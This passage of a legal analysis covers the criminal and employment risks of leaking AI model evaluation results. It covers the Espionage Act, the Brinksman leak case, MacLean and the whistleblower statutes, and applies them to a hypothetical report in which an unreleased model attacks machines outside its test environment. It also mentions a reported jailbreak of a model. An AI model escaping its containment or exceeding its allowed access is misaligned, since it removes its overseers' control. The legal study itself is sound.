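The official's position depends on whether the result was classified and whether a superior had authorised the conversation, neither of which is known. Agencies often let officials brief reporters anonymously, and an account that played down an alarming quote could have been part of such a briefing. If so, the official did nothing wrong. Without permission, the official risked workplace discipline if the result was unclassified and Espionage Act charges if it was classified, as would anyone in government who leaked a test result.

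Warner's earlier remark would not necessarily excuse the official, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. The official also went further than Warner by confirming that the test had happened and correcting the description of the result.

The Associated Press could quote Warner without legal risk because he spoke in a public session. Publishing the official's information raises the question of how far the law protects publishers of secrets, but the story contained no technical details that an attacker could use. The more immediate risk was a demand for the source's name. On 12 May Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had written that reporters with information about leakers "should not be surprised if they receive a subpoena", according to Independent Sentinel's *Leakers Are on Notice as Brennan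 Admits to Deep State Resistance* (2026). Nobody has reported a subpoena over the Mythos story.

An Anthropic employee who knew the result would have had less protection than Warner and perhaps more duties than the official. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early June that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA. It is unknown whether they took part in the test. An engineer with a security clearance would normally have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government as well as an employment contract. An engineer who disclosed a classified result could therefore lose both the clearance and the job, and could face the same criminal charges as an official.

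An employee without a clearance who heard about the result at a company meeting and disclosed it would face dismissal or a lawsuit under their contract. The Espionage Act could also apply, because it is not limited to people with clearances. Any employee could repeat Warner's public statements, but confirming them from inside knowledge is riskier, because it would tell outsiders something the NSA and Anthropic had refused to confirm.

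### Effects on Congress and policy

Warner wanted to persuade Congress to make testing before release mandatory rather than voluntary. Virtual Uncle printed a longer version of his remark, in which he expressed relief that Anthropic had built the model and warned against relying on voluntary tests by "a less ethical CEO". He had already raised the voluntary approach with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at a hearing on 3 June. Bessent defended the new executive order to him there, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The framework the White House finished in August was still voluntary. No account credits the remark with a new law or a change in testing policy.

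The export-control directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, may seem to be an effect of what Rudd said at the hearing a day earlier. Tom's Hardware suggested that his words supplied the missing explanation for the directive. The article also gave 11 June as the date of the test, but that was the date of the hearing, and the Associated Press gave no date for the test.

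There are at least two other explanations for the directive. Anthropic said the government had told it verbally about a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. Other reports collected by The CyberSec Guru cited officials' worries about a South Korean telecoms company with access to Mythos 5 and suspected links to China. Even if the NSA's result contributed, the administration didn't need to learn it from Warner, because Rudd knew it before the hearing. The directive might then have resulted from the test, but not from its disclosure.

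The NSA's access to Mythos also became uncertain that month. Defense One, citing an official second-hand, reported that the agency's red teams lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. Reuters linked the loss to the wider dispute between Anthropic and the government. Neither report attributed it to Warner's remark.

### The example report at a Senate hearing

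Warner's sentence resembles Part A of the example report because it gives a result without the technical details. But as far as anyone has shown, the Mythos test was not a safety incident. The testers wanted the model to look for weaknesses, while the model in the example attacked machines outside its test environment.

A senator who obtained the example report could read Part A aloud at a hearing without risking prosecution, even if the agency had classified it. *Gravel* would also protect reading Part B, since the Pentagon Papers in that case ran to thousands of pages. The Speech or Debate Clause probably wouldn't protect sending Part B to a newspaper or posting it online.

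The senator's immunity would not protect the official or the developer's employee if they had handed over the report unlawfully. The reporter could quote whatever the senator read aloud in open session.

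## The Brinksman prosecution and officials who leak classified information

An official who leaks a classified finding does not have the immunity that protected Senator Warner. One of the latest people to face charges under the Espionage Act is Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor whom the FBI arrested on 23 October 2026. He allegedly leaked reports about Israel and the war with Iran, not AI, but prosecutors could use the same provision against someone who gave a reporter the classified results of a model test.

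### What the FBI alleges

Brinksman joined a government agency in 2020 and moved to one of its contractors in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). He worked there as a systems integration developer and held a top-secret clearance. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the arrest followed a referral from the agency.

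Prosecutors charged him by criminal complaint, which relies on an FBI agent's sworn affidavit, and no jury has heard the evidence. The department's announcement, which Townhall's *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information* (2026) reprinted, ends with a reminder that the charges are "merely allegations".

The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarises the affidavit. The FBI alleges that between March and October 2026 Brinksman opened five classified reports he did not need for his work, and that five articles in the Substack newsletter Capital & Empire contained matching information. The newsletter's publisher, Aída Chávez, was reportedly his girlfriend. Prosecutors had not charged her when JNS's *CIA contractor charged with leaking secrets about Israel to journalist girlfriend*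 appeared in late October.

Investigators found Brinksman by identifying who had opened each report, then looking for anyone who had also visited the newsletter from the government building where he worked. No more than six people had done so. According to the affidavit, Brinksman was the only one who had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

The affidavit also alleges that Brinksman routinely opened a report in the secure facility, went out to his car, where he had left his phone, called Chávez and soon returned to work. In October investigators found a notebook on his desk with the corners torn off several pages, and the agent suggested that people take such notes to pass on quotations word for word. Phone records showed more than 800 calls or attempted calls between the two in 2026, according to Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*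 (2026).

None of this is direct evidence that he passed on a secret. Poulson called the timeline detailed but circumstantial in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”* (2026). At a hearing on 27 October, prosecutors conceded that they had found no paper copies of classified documents at Brinksman's home, and they described their search of his devices as "nascent". An FBI agent could not say whether the articles had more than one source, or whether the couple spoke more often on the days of the alleged leaks.

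The agent's second answer matters because 800 calls by October is almost three a day, so some would fall close to a publication date by chance. Reading a girlfriend's newsletter is also unremarkable. The allegation that he opened five reports outside his job is more incriminating. So are the trips to the car, if the building's access records show that he made them right after opening each report.

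Magistrate Judge William Porter ordered Brinksman's release that day. Prosecutors had argued that he might trade secrets he remembered for money or help fleeing. His public defender, Geremy Kamens, replied that this reasoning would keep every defendant accused of the same offence in jail before trial. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the release order on 28 October, according to Gosztola's *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (2026). Brinksman went to live with his mother in Maryland, under location monitoring and barred from contact with Chávez.

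News coverage through November reported no indictment or guilty plea. Prosecutors normally have 30 days after an arrest to obtain an indictment, but the parties can agree to more time, so the lack of news does not mean the case has ended.

### The elements of the offence

The complaint charges Brinksman under section 793(d) of Title 18 of the US Code. Section 793(e), a companion provision, covers people who never had a right to the material. Both come from the Espionage Act, but neither requires the defendant to have worked for a foreign power. *Trump faces Espionage Act charges, which covers a lot more than spying* (Durkin, 2023) points out that spy cases are rare and that most charges involve the unauthorised gathering, possession or transmission of sensitive information.

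To convict someone of passing on secrets, prosecutors must prove these elements:

- Possession: under section 793(d) the defendant had lawful possession of the material or lawful access to it. Under section 793(e) the possession or access was unauthorised.
- National defense: the material related to the national defense.
- Reason to believe: the defendant had reason to believe that the information could be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation.
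- Wilful transmission: the defendant deliberately gave the material to a person who was not entitled to receive it, knowing that this was unlawful.

The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count. Wilfully keeping such material can also be an offence, even if the person shows it to nobody. Section 793(d) applies when the person refuses an official demand to return it, while section 793(e) requires no demand.

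The possession element is not clear-cut. John Eisenberg, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that Brinksman "reached far outside his own duties" to obtain the secrets, which sounds like unauthorised access, yet prosecutors chose section 793(d). The Justice Department alleges that Aurelio Perez-Lugones, another contractor, repeatedly opened classified reports and copied them for a reporter. The FBI relied on section 793(e) when it applied for a search warrant in that investigation. The choice of section makes little difference to the sentence, since the maximum is the same.

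Whether prosecutors must prove the "reason to believe" element depends on the form of the leak. The statute lists documents, photographs, plans, notes and similar objects, and then adds "information". Courts have generally applied the requirement only to information that is not in one of those physical forms, such as what is said in a conversation. If Brinksman read his notes out over the phone, as the FBI suggests, prosecutors would have to prove that he had reason to expect harm to the United States or a benefit to another country. They would not have to prove this if he had handed over the reports.

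### How courts decide what counts as national defense information

The Espionage Act does not define "national defense", and section 793 does not mention classification. The Supreme Court considered the phrase in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen, had paid a US naval intelligence investigator for the contents of reports, mostly about Japanese activities. He argued that the law was too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

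The Court disagreed, holding that "national defense" covers the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness", a definition broad enough to include much intelligence work. The Justices thought the law was clear enough because it punished only people who acted in bad faith, with intent or reason to believe the information would cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage. They also held that the foreign nation need not be an enemy. The jury decides whether a particular report relates to the national defense.

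*Gorin* also suggested that information the government had already published would rarely qualify. Later courts developed this into a requirement that the government had kept the information "closely held". The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, approved that test in *United States v. Morison* (1988). It also accepted that the information had to be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy.

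Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. He argued that Congress had aimed the law at spies rather than people who leak to the press. The Fourth Circuit found no such exception in the text. Its ruling binds the Virginia court handling Brinksman's case, so his lawyers cannot expect to win there by arguing that section 793(d) excludes leaks to journalists.

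A trial court in the same district considered spoken information in *United States v. Rosen* (2006). The defendants, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, were lobbyists accused of conspiring to pass on secrets that officials had told them. Judge T. S. Ellis ruled that the government had to prove that the information was closely held and potentially damaging, and that the defendants knew this. For spoken information, he also required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009.

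This last requirement would help someone who passed on a safety finding by phone in order to protect the public. But a court may not apply it in a case against a government insider. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit was concerned that Ellis had added to the prosecution's burden. In the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, another judge in the district, Leonie Brinkema, refused to require proof of intent to cause harm. She reasoned that trained officials who have signed secrecy agreements are in a different position from lobbyists.

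Apart from Ellis's requirement, a good motive is no defence. Wilfulness concerns whether the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, and someone who leaks for the public's benefit usually knows this. The Act also has no public-interest defence, though the defendant's reasons may still affect the sentence.

A classification stamp helps prosecutors prove several of these elements. It suggests that the government held the document closely, that officials expected harm from its release and that the defendant had fair warning. But the stamp does not settle whether the information relates to the national defense. A defendant can argue that the same facts were already public or that their release could not have hurt anyone.

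### Sentences in earlier cases

Henry Kyle Frese, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked classified information to his girlfriend, a CNBC journalist, and received a 30-month sentence. Poulson reported that Judge Porter told prosecutors Frese's case was closer to Brinksman's than any they had cited.

Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, was sentenced to three years in prison after pleading guilty to two counts. He printed two top-secret documents about a foreign ally's plans against an adversary, photographed them and sent the images to people not authorized to see them, according to Space War's *Ex-CIA analyst gets three years in prison for sharing top secret information*. The documents appeared on social media in October 2024.

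Sentences can exceed ten years because the ten-year maximum applies to each count. Jack Teixeira, who leaked documents about the war in Ukraine in 2023, received 15 years, according to Iran Front Page's *US Charges CIA Official With Leaking Document On Israeli Attack On Iran*. An official who sent a reporter several evaluation reports could likewise face several counts.

The government has brought other leak cases in 2026. In April, prosecutors in North Carolina charged Courtney Williams, a retired employee of the Army's Delta Force, over information she allegedly gave to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026). Like Brinksman's, her case is about military or intelligence secrets. These cases show that the department is willing to prosecute sources, but not how it would treat a leak about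 a safety failure.

### Communications intelligence and nuclear secrets

Two narrower laws could apply to some government evaluations. One, Section 798 of Title 18, protects classified information about codes, code-breaking equipment and communications intelligence. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant expected harm. They also do not have to justify the classification, since a federal appeals court held in 1979 that it is enough that the government classified the information.

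Section 798 does not automatically cover the results of testing an AI model on hacking. But the NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. If its testers asked a model to break a cipher or attack a code machine, the section would probably cover a classified report on how the model did so. The section also applies to anyone who publishes such information.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. People often call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. It stops being Restricted Data only when the government declassifies it or removes it from the category.

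| Provision | What it covers | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified information on codes and communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | 10 years in prison |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years in prison |
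| 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Restricted Data that an official or contractor gives to an unauthorised person | Knowledge or reason to believe that it is Restricted Data | Fine |

This matters because CAISI's mandate allows it to test, with the Energy Department, whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. If a tester asks a model how to solve a design problem and it answers correctly, that answer could be Restricted Data on the government's broad reading of the definition, even if the model derived it from public sources. The marking scheme might qualify too, since it would show which answers are right. A statement that the model refused 90 of 100 questions would contain no weapons data, although the government might classify it for another reason.

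Spying cases that meet the intent requirement can lead to heavy sentences. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021) charged Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and his wife, Diana, with communicating Restricted Data and conspiring to do so. They had tried to sell secrets about submarine reactors to someone they believed represented a foreign government, and Jonathan Toebbe received a sentence of more than 19 years. If a tester instead told a reporter that a model had given dangerous answers, with no intent to help a foreign nation, prosecutors would have to turn to section 2274(b) or section 2277, and they could also consider the Espionage Act.

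### A classified version of the example report

Suppose the NSA ran the test in the example report and classified both parts, and the official who worked on the test gave Part A to the reporter. Section 793(d) would apply because the official had lawful access to the page, so the possession element would be easy to prove. The classification mark and the official's secrecy agreement would be strong evidence of wilfulness.

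The prosecution would have more trouble showing that Part A is national defense information. A test of a model's hacking ability fits *Gorin*'s broad definition, and the result is closely held because nobody outside the project knows it. But the official's lawyers could argue that disclosing Part A would not damage the country because it adds too little to what the Hugging Face break-in revealed. Prosecutors might reply that the page reveals a weakness in the NSA's test systems, which would interest a foreign intelligence service. A jury could reasonably accept either argument, and the official would have to risk a trial to learn which.

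If an official reads a sentence from the page over the phone, prosecutors have to prove that the official had reason to believe it could cause harm. They probably do not have to prove this if the official hands over the page itself, because the page is a document. This is an odd result, since the public and any foreign government learn the same thing either way.

Part B would be much easier to prosecute. It contains the technical details of the flaw, so the official would find it hard to deny having reason to believe that it could help a foreign nation. Wanting engineers to repair the flaw would not be a defence, because that concerns only motive. Section 798 would probably not apply to either part unless the test involved codes or communications intelligence.

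If the agency gave the developer's employee the classified report through official channels and the employee disclosed it, section 793(d) would apply. If a colleague without authorisation found the report and passed it on, section 793(e) would apply.

### Reporting a danger without leaking it

The main authorised channels for a person with a security clearance are inspectors general and the two congressional intelligence committees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out how employees and contractors of intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, can report concerns to Congress.

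Under the 1998 Act, the employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who normally has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If it does not, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on handling the secrets safely.

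An urgent concern includes a serious problem or deficiency in the operation of an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The example report would probably qualify if the NSA ran the test, because the agency's own containment failed. An employee who believed the developer should not release the model would have a weaker case, because a company's release decision is not an intelligence activity and officials could treat the complaint as a disagreement over policy.

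The laws against retaliation cover more subjects. A 2014 statute forbids intelligence agencies from punishing employees for lawfully reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to recipients such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. Another provision forbids agencies from revoking a security clearance as punishment for a lawful report.

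CAISI staff work for the Commerce Department, which is not an intelligence agency, so the ordinary federal whistleblower law covers them. They may take classified information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. But the law protects disclosing classified information to Congress only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. A CAISI employee who learned of a dangerous result from an NSA test would be safer going to an inspector general than to a senator.

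These protections are difficult to enforce. Intelligence employees cannot normally sue over retaliation under the 2014 statute. They complain to an inspector general and can then ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that a board reviewing a federal employee's dismissal could not reconsider the decision to deny a clearance. Employees who lose a clearance usually lose their jobs, and other employers that do classified work may not hire them.

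Political leaders can also block a complaint that an inspector general supports. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, because the Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees received it in late September, after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since amended the procedure, but the president can still remove inspectors general.

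Officials who raise concerns through an authorised channel are not protected if they later leak information. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, raised concerns about a wasteful surveillance programme with his superiors, investigators and congressional staff, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under section 793(e) with keeping national defense information at home. His lawyers argued that some of the papers related to the complaint he had supported. The case collapsed in 2011, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation, but by then he had lost his career.

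Officials who want to speak publicly can also ask their agency to clear the text in advance, as their secrecy agreements often require. Franz Boening, a CIA employee, tried this after reporting that the agency might have broken the law. He alleged that the CIA classified more than a dozen pages of already public newspaper, radio and television material, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Unlawfully Imposed Prior Restraint, Lawsuit Alleges*. An official who wanted to publish Part A would need clearance from the agency whose test had failed.

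An inspector general could receive both parts of the example report and investigate why the containment failed. But the engineers who maintain the faulty software may not have clearance, in which case the official could not lawfully send them Part B. The agency would have to share or declassify the technical details. The government has a process for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws its agencies find, and it can delay disclosure when an agency wants to keep using a flaw for intelligence work. Until the agencies disclose the flaw, other companies could keep using the same software to contain their own models.

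## The MacLean case and federal staff who disclose unclassified safety information

If the example report is unclassified, an official who gives it to a reporter faces less risk of prosecution under the Espionage Act, but the agency may still dismiss them. The leading case on when an agency can do that is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), which concerned an air marshal who gave a reporter sensitive but unclassified information.

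### The cancelled missions

Robert MacLean was an air marshal for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), protecting passenger flights from hijackers. On 26 July 2003 the TSA's parent department issued a confidential warning that al Qaeda planned to hijack passenger flights, possibly before the end of the summer. The TSA briefed all its air marshals about the plot. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message cancelling every overnight mission from Las Vegas, where he worked, until early August. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was illegal, because federal law required a marshal on every flight that presented a high security risk.

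MacLean asked a supervisor, who said the TSA had no money left for hotels. He then called the department's inspector general's office, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". After that he told a reporter at MSNBC, which published the story. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

In 2004, MacLean went on television in disguise to criticise the marshals' dress code, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted the earlier disclosure, which the TSA had not known was his. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", a category it had defined by regulation to include details of marshals' deployments. Such information is unclassified, so the TSA can share it with airport employees who have no security clearance.

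### The test in the statute

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 strengthened an earlier ban on punishing federal employees who reveal wrongdoing. Under section 2302(b)(8)(A) of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an employee can make a protected disclosure to anyone, including a reporter, on three conditions:

- The employee reasonably believes that the information is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of power, serious mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".
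- The disclosure is not "specifically prohibited by law".
- No executive order specifically requires secrecy for the information "in the interest of national defense or the conduct of foreign affairs".

A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could share it. The employee's motive does not matter.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled in 2011 that MacLean did not meet the second condition. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in 2013, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

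### Why a regulation was not enough

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven of the nine Justices, rejected both of the government's arguments. The first was that the TSA's regulations prohibited the disclosure. MacLean did not dispute this, but Roberts held that a regulation is not a "law" in this part of the statute. Congress used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, once in the sentence at issue, yet wrote only "law" in the exception. The exception for executive orders requires action by the President, so it would be odd if an agency could create an exception alone. If regulations counted as law, an agency could also have escaped the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing.

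The government's other argument was that the statute behind the regulations barred MacLean's disclosure. The statute provides that the TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosing information if the agency decides that disclosure would harm transport security. The Court held that this authorized the TSA to create a prohibition but did not itself prohibit anything. The government's own brief said the statute would not bar an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights without saying which ones. Roberts replied that the TSA, not Congress, had drawn the line between that disclosure and MacLean's.

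The government also cited a 1975 Freedom of Information Act case in which the Court had accepted that a statute can exempt information from release even if it leaves the agency some discretion. Roberts answered that an exemption only removes the duty to release information and does not prohibit its release.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She agreed that a regulation is not a law, but thought that this statute did prohibit the disclosure. She argued that "shall" is a command, and that Congress cannot list every document it wants to keep secret, so it has to let an agency identify them. She also considered the ruling narrow, because Congress could have avoided it by adding the clause "such disclosures are prohibited". In the meantime, she wrote, decisions about critical information would depend on "the whims of individual employees".

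Roberts called that kind of concern legitimate but left it to Congress and the President. Sotomayor was right that the outcome depended on drafting, so the exact wording of any secrecy rule for AI evaluations matters a great deal. Nearly nine years after MacLean's dismissal, his case went back to the Board, which still had to decide whether he met the Act's other requirements.

### A CAISI employee and the White House direction

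Suppose CAISI ran the test in the example report, nobody classified either part, and an employee gave Part A to a reporter. The Act covers CAISI's ordinary career staff, but an NSA tester working on the same evaluation would have only the narrower protections for intelligence employees.

The Act also excludes posts that the government has taken out of the competitive civil service because they involve making or advocating policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff in such posts. If the government moved an evaluator's job into this category before punishing the evaluator, the Act might no longer apply.

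The employee would first have to show that they reasonably believed Part A was evidence of danger. The Federal Circuit explained in 2010 that this depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. That case involved Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who lost her job after telling a newspaper about staff shortages. The model in the example has already reached outside machines, so the danger is not speculative. The agency could reply that the testers shut the model down. The employee would have a much stronger answer if other developers were still using the same faulty software.

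The reported White House instruction to stop publishing CAISI's assessments would not make the disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". In *MacLean* the Court held that even a formal regulation did not count as law for this purpose, and an instruction from officials is less like a law than a regulation is. A refusal to release the report under the Freedom of Information Act would usually not count either, because the Act's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not prohibit its release. However, a court might find a prohibition in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the government cited against Protect Democracy, because it requires agencies to withhold companies' reports of cyber threats "without discretion".

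The instruction is not an executive order, so it does not meet the third exception by itself. Executive Order 14409 describes only the benchmarking process as classified, so if CAISI ran a separate test, the order would not specifically require the result to be kept secret. The government could cite the order's call for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms in the voluntary framework. But that part directs agencies to write terms, much as the TSA's statute directed it to write regulations. Terms that protect a developer's intellectual property may also have little to do with national defence. This argument relies on an analogy with *MacLean*, and a court could reject it.

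The answer would change if the testers had used the classified benchmark and officials had classified the result, because the general executive order on classification would then require secrecy. The President could also sign an order specifically making unclassified results secret for national defence. Roberts wrote that such an order for the TSA's information would "undoubtedly create an exception". Labelling the results "controlled unclassified information", as agencies do with many unclassified papers, would not be enough, because under the federal rules that label does not affect whistleblower protection.

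An employee might instead want to reveal the instruction itself. The Act does not protect someone who only disagrees with a lawful policy decision. But a 2012 amendment covers evidence of "censorship", which it defines as an effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship will cause one of the harms in the Act, such as a specific danger to public safety. A complaint that CAISI's reports helped American businesses would probably fail this test. An employee would have a much better case if they revealed that officials had suppressed information about a containment failure while other companies kept using the same software.

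### Information that came from the developer

Some of the information in the example report may have come from the developer, and the employee has far less protection for disclosing that information. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, certain business information they learn through their work, including information about a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". A convicted employee faces up to one year in prison and must be removed from the job.

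The Trade Secrets Act applies directly to employees, even if no agency has written regulations. It also lists particular types of information, which makes it specific enough under the standard the Federal Circuit used in MacLean's case. A disclosure that violated the Act would very probably be "specifically prohibited by law", so the employee would lose whistleblower protection for making it publicly, however serious the danger.

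The Act's literal wording could cover almost any information about a company. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that it reaches at least as far as Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so it prohibits disclosing confidential commercial information that the exemption alone would only allow agencies to withhold. But Exemption 4 does not cover information the government produced itself, and much of an evaluation report records what the government's own testers saw.

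NIST has not released the terms of its testing agreements with developers, so outsiders cannot say exactly what they forbid. A promise of confidentiality in an agreement is not a "law" under *MacLean*. If it were, an agency could avoid the whistleblower statute by signing a contract. But Congress can give such a promise statutory force, as it did for cooperative research and development agreements, a standard contract between federal laboratories and companies.

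In the statute on those agreements (15 U.S.C. 3710a), Congress itself prohibits disclosure of confidential business information that the company supplied. The agency "may" protect comparable information that the joint research produced, for up to five years. Because this second rule gives the agency a choice, like the TSA's statute, it probably does not defeat whistleblower protection. If CAISI's agreements are of this kind, whistleblower protection depends heavily on whether the company supplied the information or the joint research produced it.

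The table shows how these rules apply to an employee who reasonably believes the unclassified report shows a danger and gives it to a reporter.

| Content | Who produced it | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Part A: an unreleased model left its test environment | The agency | Probably protected, though less clearly if the wording identifies the developer |
| Part B: the flaw in the isolating software | The agency, if its testers found the flaw | Probably protected, unless a company supplied the details in confidence |
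| Part B: the steps the model took | The agency, by observing the developer's product | Uncertain, because the steps may reveal the developer's instructions or methods |
| Part B: the developer's settings, safeguards or test-system design | The developer | Probably not protected |

The whistleblower test does not weigh the benefit of a disclosure against its risks. An employee who published the unrepaired software flaw might keep the job, even though attackers could use the information. Revealing a harmless detail of the developer's test system could still lead to dismissal and prosecution.

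The employee would be safer reporting to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, because the conditions about prohibited disclosures and executive orders do not apply to those reports. The employee could therefore give either of them the whole of Part B. The Act also protects reports of unclassified information to Congress. Such reports are probably "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act, most clearly when they go to a committee that oversees the agency.

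The U.S. Code forbids agencies to enforce a nondisclosure agreement that restricts reports of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel, and requires each agreement to include a statement of employees' rights. These rules may soon matter more because the administration was considering a large expansion of agencies' nondisclosure agreements in September 2026, according to Wagner (2026). Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they are disciplined for violating such agreements.

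### Testers who work for contractors

An engineer at a private firm that tests models for CAISI is not a federal employee and cannot rely on *MacLean*. The engineer's main protection is 41 U.S.C. 4712, which covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients at most civilian agencies. A similar statute covers the Defense Department and NASA. Both statutes protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and employees cannot sign these rights away, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026).

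Section 4712 protects reports only to listed recipients, which include members and committees of Congress, inspectors general, federal officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and the firm's own managers. Reporters are not on the list. A CAISI employee who gave Part A to a newspaper might keep the job, but the firm could dismiss its engineer for doing the same. Section 4712 would protect the engineer for taking the page to an inspector general or a senator.

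Protection under section 4712 also depends on a federal contract or grant. A developer that lends CAISI a model under a voluntary agreement does not obviously have either, so its staff may not be covered.

Section 4712 does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to what a contractor's employee discovers while working for one. If the same firm tested models for CAISI and for the NSA, its engineers would be protected only for the CAISI work. In a joint test, an employer could argue that a finding related to the NSA's activities and was therefore excluded. If the argument succeeded, the engineer would have to use the separate procedures for intelligence contractors.

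Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, complicates reports to Congress. It requires contractors to notify the White House and their agencies "immediately" of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. The National Law Review explains that the order does not amend the whistleblower statutes, and that employers generally cannot make employees seek approval before a protected report. But a committee that receives a tip will often ask the firm for documents, and the firm could then have to notify the White House.

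If an official then asks the firm to punish the engineer, the existing statutes still forbid retaliation unless the request is a mandatory order within the official's legal authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under the November order could qualify.

Congress has been working on the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, which deals with reprisals ordered by officials. The bill would also extend protection beyond employees to a wider group of "protected individuals", according to *Senate mulls expanding whistleblower protections for contractors*. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, on 21 May (U.S. Congress, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026), and the House unanimously passed a companion bill on 20 July (National Whistleblower Center, *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors*,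 2026).

Neither chamber had finished with the other's bill by the end of November. The House debated S. 4631 on 30 November, and the ayes won a voice vote. Representative Grothman of Wisconsin, who had brought the bill to the floor, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Even if the House passed the bill, it might not go to the President next, because the House had scheduled it "as amended", according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), and the Senate would have to accept any changes.

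### Enforcement since 2025

A federal employee who suffers retaliation usually complains to the Office of Special Counsel, which can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to order a remedy. If the Office has not acted after 120 days, the employee can take the case to the Board without it. An employee who has been dismissed can also appeal directly to the Board. The employee must prove that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The agency can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

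All of these bodies lost leaders in early 2025. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January. In February he removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a member of the Board, Cathy Harris, both of whom challenged their removal in court. The Board lost its quorum that spring and regained it in October. Without a quorum, its administrative judges could still decide cases, but the Board could not rule on appeals from their decisions. The Board had also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, which left it with a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

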